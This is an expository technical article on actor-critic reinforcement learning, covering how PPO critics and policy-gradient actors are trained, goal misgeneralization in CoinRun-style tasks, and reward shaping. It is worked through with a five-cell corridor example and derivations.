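# Why temporal-difference critics and policy-gradient actors can learn different objectives

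## Actors, critics and the sense in which they have objectives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring in a numerical reward. Actor-critic methods are reinforcement learning algorithms that train two functions. The actor, also called the policy, chooses the actions. The critic, also called the value network, estimates how much reward the policy will collect from then on. Both are usually neural networks, and they learn from the same experience under different rules. Training fits the critic to target numbers by regression, while it changes the actor only by making actions more or less probable according to how much better or worse than expected they turned out.

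An actor and a critic can both fit their training data well and still respond differently once the situation changes. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an actor and critic trained on the video game CoinRun had learned different proxies for the reward, meaning things that merely went along with it in training. On a common account, by contrast, the critic tracks the reward while the actor pursues a proxy. Deciding between these views requires definitions and care with the word "objective".

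### States, rewards and values

At each step the agent is in some state s, which in a video game might be the picture on the screen. It takes an action a, and the environment responds with a reward r and a new state. An episode is one run from a start to an ending, such as a finished level. The policy, written π(a|s), gives a probability to each action in each state, and the agent acts by drawing from those probabilities. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones discounted by a factor gamma (γ) per step:

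return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

With gamma at 0.9, a reward three steps further away is weighted by 0.729. With gamma at 0.999, which Langosco and colleagues used, a reward a thousand steps away is still weighted by more than a third.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, set out the remaining definitions, which are standard. The value V(s) is the return to expect, on average, from state s if the current policy acts from there on. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and the policy acts after that. The advantage is the gap between them:

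A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means that the action is better than the policy's average in that state. All three quantities depend on the policy as well as the reward, so they generally change when the policy changes, even if the reward does not.

A corridor of five cells illustrates this. The agent starts in one of cells 1 to 4 and can step left or right (a step left in cell 1 leaves it where it is). A coin lies in cell 5, against the wall at the right-hand end. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. There is no other reward. The agent sees the whole corridor, including the coin and wall, and the discount factor gamma is 0.9. The layout is a small version of the CoinRun levels on which Langosco and colleagues trained their agent. In those levels, the coin was worth 10 and always sat at the right end next to a wall, and touching it ended the level.

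Take the policy "always right". From cell 4 the next step reaches the coin, so V is 1. From cell 3 the coin is one step further away and V is 0.9, from cell 2 it is 0.81, and from cell 1 it is 0.729. A single step to the left, followed by "always right" again, costs a little each time:

| Cell | V for "always right" | Q for a step left | Advantage of a step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.656 | −0.073 |
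| 2 | 0.81 | 0.656 | −0.154 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.729 | −0.171 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.81 | −0.19 |

The advantage of a step right is zero in every cell, even though it is the best possible action. The advantage compares an action with the policy's own average, and this policy always steps right.

### One cycle of PPO

Most of the relevant experiments use proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO repeats one cycle until training ends.

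The program begins the cycle by running several copies of the environment for a fixed number of steps under the current policy. It records every state, action and reward, along with the probability the policy gave to each action. In the CoinRun experiments, each worker process ran 64 copies for 256 steps, or 16,384 steps per worker. If the recording stops in the middle of an episode, the program uses the critic's estimate for the last state in place of the rewards it did not record.

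The program then turns the record into scores for the actions and targets for the critic. Both start from the TD error (TD for temporal difference):

δ = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

Here V is the critic's estimate, not the true value, and s′ is the next state. The TD error measures how much better a step turned out than the critic predicted. If the critic is exactly right, the TD error equals the advantage on average, as Schulman and colleagues showed (2015). If the critic is wrong, its error affects the score. PPO therefore usually adds the TD errors of later steps, multiplying each by γλ for every step of delay. This method is called generalized advantage estimation (GAE). Its parameter lambda (λ), between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the critic instead of on observed rewards.

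Suppose an episode in the corridor starts in cell 3, and the agent steps left by mistake and then right three times to the coin. A new critic that outputs 0 everywhere gives TD errors of 0, 0, 0 and 1. With lambda at 0.95, the four advantage estimates are 0.625, 0.731, 0.855 and 1. The mistaken step gets a positive estimate because the agent later reached the coin. If the critic has already learned the always-right values, the estimates for the same four steps are −0.171, 0, 0 and 0, so only the mistaken step gets a negative estimate. The reward is identical in both cases, so what the actor learns from an episode depends heavily on the state of the critic.

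A common way to compute the critic's targets is to add each advantage estimate to the critic's old output for that state. These targets are bootstrapped, meaning they combine observed reward with the critic's own estimates for later states. The program treats them as fixed numbers during the update, as the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) specifies, so the update moves the critic toward the targets without changing them.

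Last come the updates themselves. Schulman and colleagues, in the PPO paper, combine everything into one quantity that the program tries to make large:

actor term − c₁·(V(s) − target)² + c₂·entropy

The actor term grows when the policy gives more probability to actions with positive advantage estimates and less to those with negative ones. Clipping removes any further gain from an action once its probability has changed by more than a set fraction (0.2 in the paper's example) in the direction that increases the term. The middle term is the critic's squared error. The entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability more evenly, which keeps the agent trying different actions. The constants c₁ and c₂ weight the critic and entropy terms.

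In PPO, the actor and critic usually update together, though outlines of actor-critic methods often list the critic's update first. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes an inner loop that adjusts the parameters of both. For CoinRun, the loop made three passes over the data, split into eight batches of 2,048 steps. The program computes the actor's advantage estimates before the loop begins, so what the critic learns in one cycle can improve them only in the next. After the loop, the program discards the data and collects more with the new policy.

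How separate the actor and critic are depends partly on whether they share a network. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coupled agents, in which actor and critic are two small output modules on one shared network, from decoupled agents, in which each has a full network. It found that decoupled networks extract different information from the same observations. In a decoupled agent, the critic affects the actor only through the advantage estimates. In a coupled agent, the critic's squared error also changes the features that the actor uses. Langosco and colleagues used a coupled agent in CoinRun, with both modules on top of one convolutional network, so sharing features does not by itself force actor and critic to agree.

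### Three meanings of "objective"

Saying that a network "has an objective" can mean at least three things. The objective may be the training loss, which is the formula whose value training pushes up or down. It may be the learned function, which is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the network computes after training. Or it may be the apparent aim, which is the goal that the network's output seems to serve in new situations.

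| | Critic | Actor |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Squared gap between its output and a target return | Advantage-weighted change in action probabilities, with clipping and an entropy bonus |
| Learned function | A number for each state | A probability for each action in each state |
| Apparent aim | None of its own; one can ask what a policy that sought high outputs would do | The reward that the agent's behavior seems to maximize |

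The distinction determines what evidence a claim needs. Claims about regression targets, lambda, clipping or entropy bonuses concern the training loss, and a reader can check them against the algorithm. A claim that a critic's output rises near a wall concerns the learned function, so checking it requires a trained network and some chosen inputs. A claim that a policy "pursues" the coin describes an apparent aim, so testing it requires a situation in which going for the coin looks different from going for something else.

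Inferring a system's apparent aim from its training loss is a mistake. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) notes that every AI system is produced by optimizing for something, but the system itself may or may not optimize for anything. The paper calls the learning algorithm the base optimizer, and a trained network that runs its own optimization a mesa-optimizer. A network can appear to have an aim without being a mesa-optimizer. The policy "always move right" involves no search or planning, yet an observer would naturally describe it as heading for the wall.

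Turner (2022) makes the related argument, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward drives the network's updates in PPO and similar algorithms, but the trained policy need not aim at it. Suppose that an agent gets reward only on reaching a goal, and that the goal is the only red object around. Then training that selects for reward selects just as strongly for reaching the goal as for reaching red objects. This follows from the setup, whereas Turner's further prediction, that such agents will not come to seek the reward signal primarily for its own sake, depends on how real networks develop. The corridor example relies only on the weaker claim that a training loss can fit several aims at once.

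The critic calls for a separate caution, because its output is easy to mistake for a preference. When the critic gives cell 4 a higher number than cell 1, the number is a forecast of return, in the way that a thermometer reading is a measurement of heat and not a liking for it. Its training loss contains nothing that favors high outputs. If the critic outputs 3 for cell 4, where the true value is 1, training pulls the output down, and if it outputs 0.5, training pulls it up. Nor does the critic choose anything. In PPO the actions come from the policy alone, and after training one could delete the critic without changing a single move. (Algorithms such as Q-learning are different: there the agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, so the estimates do steer behavior directly.)

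It is still reasonable to say that a critic has learned a proxy, if this means that the learned function depends on some feature, such as nearness to a wall, that predicted the return in training but need not predict it elsewhere. Such a critic can also harm the policy during training, because its errors enter the advantage estimates used to update it.

### Proxies, misgeneralization and underspecification

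The usual terms for the actor's objectives come from Langosco and colleagues. The intended objective is the training reward R, here the reward for reaching the coin. The behavioral objective is a reward R′ that the policy appears to optimize when its situation changes. A proxy is a feature or aim that coincides with the intended objective in training but may not elsewhere. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new environment still acts capably but appears to optimize an R′ different from R, and gets low reward as a result. Getting stuck in a corner is a capability failure instead.

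Telling the two failures apart requires a test of whether behavior is goal-directed. Langosco and colleagues propose a statistical test that compares two explanations of an agent's path. The path comes either from an "agent" that pursues some reward function, averaged over a range of possible rewards, or from a "device" that follows a fixed rule from observations to actions, averaged over possible rules. A case counts as goal misgeneralization if the agent explanation makes the observed paths more probable on average and test reward is low. On a 20-by-20 grid, paths that headed efficiently for the goal's former location got a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, and paths that mostly wandered at random got 0.067. The test sorted these correctly, but the researchers had constructed the paths by hand to represent each type. The result therefore shows that the definition is coherent but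 is little evidence of how the test would perform on trained networks. The researchers call the test practically limited because the calculation becomes intractable in large environments.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a broader definition that covers learning systems outside reinforcement learning. A model's behavior is consistent with a goal if that behavior can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well. The paper states that this does not imply that the model represents the goal internally or desires to pursue it. It also requires that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get the model to perform it. Without this condition, an agent that could no longer reach the coin might count as having the wrong goal.

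Neither definition fixes how low "low reward" has to be, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. This is a gap for borderline cases, but it does not matter much in the corridor. In the test version, the agent starts in cell 3, the coin is in cell 1, and the wall is where it was. Under the policy "always right", the agent walks to the wall and stays there, for a return of 0. Two steps to the left would have earned 0.9.

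Training could not have prevented this, because "go right" and "go to the coin" prescribe the same action in every state the agent met. The two therefore have identical training losses, and more practice on the same corridor would not separate them. This condition is called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified when it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The paper shows that predictors from the same procedure, differing in something as arbitrary as the random seed, could behave very differently under tests designed to probe them. Its evidence comes from fields such as medical imaging and language processing, not from actors or critics, but the definition applies to each of the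 two networks separately.

So the critic is underspecified as well. One critic might compute its number from the distance to the wall, another from the distance to the coin. In training both output 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. In the test corridor they part:

| Cell | Critic that uses distance to the wall | Critic that uses distance to the coin | True V of "always right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |
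| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 |

Neither critic is correct. The one that follows the coin gives the value of a policy that walks to the coin, but this agent will walk right and find nothing, so an accurate forecast would be 0 in all three cells. "Tracks the reward" could therefore mean either following the coin or forecasting the return that the current policy will get, and these give different values in the test corridor.

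Exact ties of this kind are the clearest cases, but a proxy can also survive when the data contain evidence against it. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always around and shields were useful. In 200-step test episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, even though it had been rewarded for apples and had never received a positive reward for a shield. Preferring shields had been good enough in the short episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, did not make this mistake.

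Langosco and colleagues suggest that when training leaves the objective open, networks will tend toward proxies that are easier to learn than the intended objective, either because the proxies rest on simpler features or because they give more frequent feedback. It is hard to say in advance which features count as simple. In one of their mazes, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time, following color over shape. Brown and Young (2026) also trained PPO agents to reach objects in mazes, but found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that shape tended to matter more than color.

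The resulting behavior is often still orderly. Brown and Young placed 108 agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and scored each object based on an agent's choices. In about 90% of cases, the scores correctly predicted which object in a new pair the agent would reach more often, although the training loss did not require consistent preferences between objects. This is good evidence that "apparent aim" describes something real in policies. It is not evidence about critics, because Brown and Young did not study their outputs.

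### The claim under test

The common claim that the critic tracks the reward while the policy pursues a proxy does not follow from the definitions of either network, and the CoinRun result is evidence against the part about the critic. The claim is plausible on the surface because the critic trains on targets computed from rewards, while the actor receives reward information only through the advantage estimates in the policy gradient. But that argument is about training losses, and the claim is about what the trained networks do. The claim also uses "objective" in two senses, since "tracks the reward" describes the function the critic has learned and "pursues a proxy" describes the policy's apparent aim.

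A fair test has to compare the critic's outputs across states where the coin and the wall are separated with the direction the policy moves from those same states. In the corridor, cell 3 would not show whether the critic tracks the coin or the wall, because its output there would be 0.9 either way. Cells 2 and 4 would show the difference.

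## What the critic is trained to predict

A critic's training loss is the average squared gap between its output and a target:

loss = average of (V(s) − target)²

The critic is trained to minimize squared error, and the number with the smallest average squared error against a set of numbers is their mean. If the agent passes through a state many times and collects a different return each time, the loss is lowest when the critic outputs the average return, which is the state's value under the current policy. A critic trained on observed returns would therefore learn the true values, given enough data and a flexible enough network. Most PPO critics train on targets that also contain the critic's own estimates, so this result does not directly apply to them.

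### Three kinds of target

The one-step target, r + γ·V(s′), adds one observed reward to the critic's discounted estimate for the next state. Learning from this target is called TD(0). The full observed return uses every reward up to the end of the episode and no estimate. The lambda-return is a weighted average of the targets that use one observed reward, two, three and so on. Each further reward multiplies the weight by λ, so λ = 0 gives the one-step target and λ = 1 gives the full return. PPO's usual target, the critic's old output plus the GAE advantage estimate, equals the lambda-return.

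The earlier corridor episode, in which the agent starts in cell 3, steps left by mistake and then walks right to the coin, gives these targets for a new critic that outputs 0 everywhere:

| Step | Cell | One-step target | Lambda-return (λ = 0.95) | Full return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.855 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cell 3 appears twice, once before a step left and once before a step right. The critic has only one output for the cell, so if it trained on the full returns of this episode alone, it would converge to the mean of the cell's two returns, about 0.81. The choice of target matters most early in training. If the critic already had the values for always stepping right, all three columns would contain 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

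### Holding the target still

A one-step target includes the critic's output for the next state, but PPO holds the target fixed during an update. Textbooks call this a semi-gradient method because it follows only part of the gradient of the squared gap between the critic's prediction and the target.

If the critic outputs 1 for cell 4 and 0 for cell 3, the one-step target for cell 3 is 0.9. Raising the output for cell 3 or lowering the output for cell 4 would close the gap between cell 3's output and its target. The full gradient would do some of both, making the correct estimate for cell 4 wrong. The semi-gradient changes only the output for cell 3, so information about the reward spreads backwards from the coin to earlier cells.

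The table below shows this for the policy "always right". Each sweep sets every cell to its one-step target, computed from the values before the sweep.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After sweep 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After sweep 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After sweep 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After sweep 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Training on full returns would reach the last row in one sweep. Lambda-returns with λ = 0.95 would give 0.625, 0.731, 0.855 and 1 after one sweep, and 0.724, 0.808, 0.9 and 1 after two. A neural critic moves only part of the way toward its targets in each cycle, and changing its output for one cell usually changes its output for the others too.

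After sweep 1, cell 1 matches its target because both are 0, but its true value is 0.729. An output can therefore be close to a bootstrapped target and still be wrong. Bhandari, Russo and Singal (2018) point out in *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* that the steps of temporal-difference learning do not follow the gradient of any fixed loss function. Each step solves a slightly different regression problem, whose targets depend on the solution to the last one.

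### The target depends on the policy

Once the values have settled, they depend on the reward, the discount factor and the policy. The coin is worth 1 in every row of this table:

| Policy and discount | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right, γ = 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Left or right with equal probability, γ = 0.9 | 0.275 | 0.336 | 0.472 | 0.712 |
| Always right, γ = 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

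As an actor that starts out moving at random learns to walk right, the correct prediction for cell 1 rises from 0.275 to 0.729, although the reward stays the same. The critic has to follow this change. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, call critic learning "a tracking problem" because the states in the data and the critic's targets both change as the actor does. They prove limits on how far a PPO critic can lag behind, but only if the critic can represent the policy's values exactly and the actor changes by a limited amount in each cycle. They state that the guarantee does not cover unrestricted neural networks.

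The dependence on the policy also complicates pretraining a critic. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) first trains an actor to imitate an expert. The imitator only approximates the expert and may collect less reward, so the paper runs the imitator and fits the critic to the returns it collects, rather than to the expert's recorded returns. The paper presents the need for these extra runs as a hypothesis, but the reasoning follows from the definition of value.

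So a critic can be correct to give a low value to a state next to the coin, because the policy it evaluates may be bad at reaching the coin.

### Different rewards, same values

The critic never outputs a reward, and its outputs pin the reward down only loosely. Someone who knew the policy and how the environment responds to each action could work backwards from the values:

average reward on leaving s = V(s) − γ·(average V of the next state)

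State values determine only the average reward in each state, taken over the policy's actions. Any two reward functions with the same averages give the same state values under that policy, so the critic's targets are the same on average for both.

Under "always right", three different rewards for the corridor give the same values of 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The first pays 1 for reaching the coin, and the second pays 1 for reaching the right-hand wall. The third pays 1 for the coin and 5 for every step left in cell 1, where the agent bumps into the end of the corridor and stays put. The best policy for the third reward is to stay in cell 1 and step left forever, for a return of 50. The critic's targets don't reflect this because the agent never steps left.

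More exploration would reveal the third reward, since a few leftward steps in cell 1 would raise the targets there. But it would not distinguish the coin reward from the wall reward, because in this layout the two are equal for every possible move.

Chance adds a further ambiguity. An action that always gives a reward of 1 has the same expected return as one that gives 2 or 0 with equal probability, if they lead to equally good states. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves more generally that knowing Q for every state and action determines the reward, except that reward can be shifted among an action's possible outcomes as long as its average stays the same. State values contain less information than Q because they also average over actions.

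### How far off a bootstrapped critic can settle

The corridor critic could store any number for any cell. Realistic critics cannot represent every function, and their approximation errors get into their own training targets. *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) bounds the error this can cause in a linear critic, which adds up fixed features of the state, each multiplied by a learned weight.

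The critic is trained on states in the order a fixed policy visits them. Error is the root-mean-square gap between the critic's outputs and the true values, with each state weighted by how often the policy visits it. With suitably shrinking step sizes, the critic's weights converge, and the resulting critic is the best linear fit to its own targets.

Let e be the critic's error in that limit, and b the smallest error that any choice of weights could achieve. Part of e comes from the limits of the features, and this part is b. The rest comes from errors that the targets inherit from the critic's own estimates. A one-step target discounts the next state's estimate by γ, so it passes on at most γ·e. A lambda-return relies less on estimates and passes on at most κ·e, where κ = γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ). Therefore e ≤ b + κ·e, and rearranging gives the result:

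e ≤ b · (1 − γλ)/(1 − γ)

At λ = 1 the targets contain no estimates, the factor is 1, and the critic reaches the best fit its features allow. At λ = 0 the factor is 1/(1 − γ), which grows quickly as γ approaches 1. A footnote in the same paper gives a sharper factor, (1 − γλ)/√((1 − γ)(1 + γ − 2γλ)), and credits it to V. Papavassiliou. The two compare as follows:

| λ | Factor at γ = 0.99 | Sharper factor at γ = 0.99 | Factor at γ = 0.999 | Sharper factor at γ = 0.999 |
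|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 7.1 | 1,000 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 6.0 | 1.8 | 51 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These are upper bounds, and the actual error can be much smaller. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the critic can output only one number for the whole corridor, and the agent walks from cell 1 to the coin in every episode. (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved their theorem for processes that never end, but note that the ideas carry over to ones that do.) Trained on full returns, the critic converges to the average value, 0.860. Trained on one-step targets, it converges to 0.769, because three of its four targets are its own output discounted by 0.9. With λ = 0.95, it converges to 0.855. The one-step critic's error is about a third larger than the smallest possible error, while the original bound is ten times that minimum.

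The bound also implies that a linear critic whose features can express the true values will learn them for any λ. Bootstrapping makes an existing approximation error worse, but it does not create one. Lambda below 1 can still be worth the price, because experiments often find that it speeds up learning. (Its effect on the actor's updates is a separate matter.)

PPO in practice violates several of the theorem's conditions. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy say that their analysis does not apply while the policy is changing, although it applies again if the policy settles down. It also does not apply to nonlinear critics. They constructed an example with three states and no reward, so every true value is 0, in which a nonlinear critic's outputs grow without limit under TD(0). They described this critic as somewhat contrived and left open whether neural networks could behave this way. Even a linear critic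 can fail to converge if states appear in the training data with different frequencies than they do under the policy. The error measure also gives no weight to states that the policy never visits, so the bound does not limit the critic's outputs there.

### How accurate neural critics are

For neural critics, the question therefore has to be answered by experiment, and the results are mixed. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) trained PPO and a related algorithm on simulated robots. On states kept out of training, the critics' outputs were close to the bootstrapped targets, but on a walking task they were off by about 50% from the returns the policy actually collected. Plots for other tasks were similar. The critics had solved the regression problem without learning the true values, the same failure that occurred in cell 1 of the corridor after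 the first sweep.

A critic trained without bootstrapping can still miss changes in value. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied language models that solve mathematics problems and receive a reward of 1 or 0 only at the end. They set both γ and λ to 1, which removes bootstrapping and gives every intermediate state in a response the same target, the final reward R. To estimate the true value of an intermediate state, they sampled many continuations from it and counted how often they succeeded. These estimates often jumped at particular steps of a solution, while the critic's output stayed nearly flat.

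They trace part of the problem to an identity. For the critic's outputs v along one response,

average of (v − R)² = (average v − R)² + variance of v

so any variation within the response adds to the loss for that response. This does not move the minimum of the loss over unlimited data, which is still at the true values, because responses that share a state can end differently. It does make a flat critic an easy solution when data are limited. They also found that neighboring states, which differ by one word fragment, push the critic's weights in nearly the same direction. Applying the loss at only a few widely spaced positions in each response cut the error against the sampled values by 36%, 11% and 21% at three points along the response. The flattening also appeared in a small grid maze, where larger mazes gave smoother and less accurate values under the same training settings.

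Other recent work on language models suggests the same. *VinePPO* (2024) compared a PPO critic with averages over 256 sampled continuations and found that the critic was highly biased, often classifying bad states as good and vice versa. Its errors grew later in the solution. The paper hypothesizes that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memory there. This would fit the argument that training constrains a critic only near its data. *Hista and Numca* (2026) concluded that PPO's value estimates are little more than the average reward for a group of answers.

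Critics do learn something about returns, however. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) tested PPO on a simulated trading game and found that the critics could distinguish states with generally higher remaining returns from states with lower ones, but could not reliably distinguish the effects of two similar actions. This suggests that neural critics capture broad differences between the states they train on and often miss finer ones.

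### What "reward-tracking" can mean

A critic is reward-tracking in the sense that, in the states the current policy visits during training, its output approximates the discounted reward that this policy will go on to collect, subject to the errors above. If the reward in those states changed, the targets would change too, and further training would move the critic toward the new targets. This definition does not cover states outside the training data.

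In the test corridor, for example, the critic that uses distance to the wall is wrong in every cell the agent walks through. Resuming training there would eventually correct it, but slowly with one-step targets. If the critic's rule is extended by one cell, it outputs 1.11 at the wall. The targets for cells 3 and 4 are then 0.9 and 1, which the critic already outputs. The target differs from the output only at the wall, where the agent stays and the target is 1 instead of 1.11. After ten sweeps, the output for cell 4 would still be 0.39. Full returns would set every target to 0 immediately.

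A critic that had learned distance to the coin would immediately show gaps between its predictions and their targets. It would output 0.9 for cell 3 and 0.81 for cell 4, so its target for cell 3 would be 0.729. The critic that ignores the coin would have a lower one-step loss than this one, because its proxy happens to match where the policy is going.

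## How much reward information reaches the actor

The critic has to predict how much reward is coming, while the actor only has to learn which actions bring more of it. The actor's update rule discards much of what the critic must learn, and the rule's derivation shows which information reaches the actor.

### Deriving the policy gradient

Let θ be the actor's parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network, and let J be the policy's average return from the start of an episode. The gradient ∇J lists how quickly J changes with each parameter, so moving θ a small distance along ∇J raises J.

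Suppose first that the agent makes only one choice per episode. Then J is the average of the action values, weighted by the policy's probabilities:

J = Σ π(a)·Q(a)

The sum runs over the actions. The environment fixes the Q values, so only the probabilities change with θ:

∇J = Σ ∇π(a)·Q(a)

The agent cannot compute this sum directly, because it tries one action at a time and does not see what the others would have earned. But the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇log π(a) = ∇π(a)/π(a), and so ∇π(a) = π(a)·∇log π(a). Substituting this turns the sum into an average over the actions the policy actually takes:

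∇J = average of ∇log π(a)·Q(a)

The agent can estimate the policy gradient by taking an action a and multiplying its value, Q, by the score function, ∇log π(a). The score function is the direction in which to move the parameters to make a more probable. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced REINFORCE, a family of algorithms that use the observed reward in place of Q. He proved that their average update follows the gradient when reward comes immediately after the action and when a single reward comes at the end of an episode.

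Most tasks have rewards along the way, and an early choice changes which states come later, so the Q values depend on θ too. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, showed how to handle this. Since V(s) is the sum of π(a|s)·Q(s, a) over actions, the product rule gives

∇V(s) = Σ ∇π(a|s)·Q(s, a) + Σ π(a|s)·∇Q(s, a)

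Call the first sum g(s). For the second, recall that Q(s, a) is the average immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. The reward and the environment's response to an action do not depend on θ, so only the next state's value contributes to ∇Q:

∇V(s) = g(s) + γ·(average ∇V of the next state)

This has the same form as the definition of value, with g in place of the reward. Applying it repeatedly, from the start of an episode onwards, gives g(s₀) + γ·g(s₁) + γ²·g(s₂) and so on, averaged over episodes. Rewriting each g with the score function produces the policy gradient theorem:

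∇J = average of Σ γᵗ·∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)·Q(sₜ, aₜ)

Here the sum runs over the steps t of an episode. The formula contains no derivative of how often the agent visits each state, although changing the policy changes those frequencies. This makes it possible to estimate the gradient from recorded episodes. (PPO's objective leaves out the factor γᵗ, so later steps weigh more than they do in the exact gradient.)

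### Why a baseline drops out

Now subtract from Q any quantity b(s) that depends only on the state. In each state, this changes g(s) by

Σ ∇π(a|s)·b(s) = b(s)·∇(Σ π(a|s)) = b(s)·∇1 = 0

The first step takes b(s) out of the sum, because it is the same for every action. The second uses the fact that the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their total has no gradient. The expected update is therefore the same for every baseline, however inaccurate. Choosing b(s) = V(s) gives the advantage form that PPO estimates:

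∇J = average of Σ γᵗ·∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)·A(sₜ, aₜ)

The proof requires that the baseline b not depend on the action the agent took, because otherwise b could not be factored out of the sum over actions. Williams's theorem has the same condition. Under this condition, errors in the critic's estimate for the current state do not bias the actor's gradient estimate, but errors in its estimates for later states can when those estimates replace observed rewards. The section on lambda discusses these later-state errors.

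### What the actor does not learn

In one state, a policy chooses left or right with probability 0.5 each. It stores a number for each action, called its preference, and chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to its preference. The score function is +0.5 for the sampled action's preference and −0.5 for the other's. In one version of the task, right returns 10 and left returns 9. In the other, right returns 1 and left returns 0. The table gives the resulting change in the preference for right.

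| Returns (right, left) | Baseline | Change if the agent goes right | Change if it goes left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9 | 0 | +5 | −4.5 | +0.25 |
| 10, 9 | 9.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The average update is 0.25 in every row, but the critic must learn a value of 9.5 in one version and 0.5 in the other. Only the gap between the two returns affects the actor's average update. Doubling the gap would double the update, but adding the same amount to both returns would leave it unchanged.

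The same split holds with more actions. Every action value is the sum of a level and a difference, Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a). The critic is trained to predict the level, and the actor's expected update uses the differences. Similarly, Sutton and colleagues require an actor-critic algorithm's approximate action values to get the actions' relative values right in each state, but not their absolute values or how the level varies from state to state.

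The levels of later states matter to the actor. In the corridor, stepping right from cell 3 has a higher action value than stepping left because cell 4 has a higher value than cell 2. But the actor never needs the level of the state in which it is choosing, although the critic has to learn it.

### Reward shaping

Designers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. One form of it moves the critic's targets while leaving the actor's advantages alone. Pick any function Φ of the state, called a potential, with Φ = 0 once the episode has ended. Then add this to the reward for each step from s to s′:

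F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, the discounted extra rewards sum to −Φ(s₀). The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on, so all the later potential terms cancel. Every return from a state s therefore falls by Φ(s), whatever the agent does. For every policy, Q(s, a) and V(s) both fall by this amount, so the advantages and the best actions stay the same.

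Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that potential-based reward shaping preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, the only other reward change guaranteed to preserve it is multiplying the reward by a positive constant.

If the potential in the corridor equals the values for "always right", the shaped reward for a step right is 0 in every cell, including the last, where the coin's reward of 1 cancels the loss of potential. The shaped reward for a step left equals its advantage in the earlier table.

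| Cell | V, coin reward | V, shaped reward | Advantage of a step left, either reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0 | −0.073 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.154 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | −0.19 |

Two agents that follow this policy, one with each reward, need different critics. One critic must encode the distance to the coin, and the other can output 0 everywhere. If both critics are accurate, the two actors receive the same advantage at every step. Inaccurate critics also give the actors the same advantages if their outputs differ by exactly Φ, because the two agents' TD errors are then equal.

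The potential can be unrelated to the task. If it depended on the background color, the critic would need the color to predict returns, but the actor's correct advantages would not depend on it. A critic can therefore need a feature that is useless for choosing actions.

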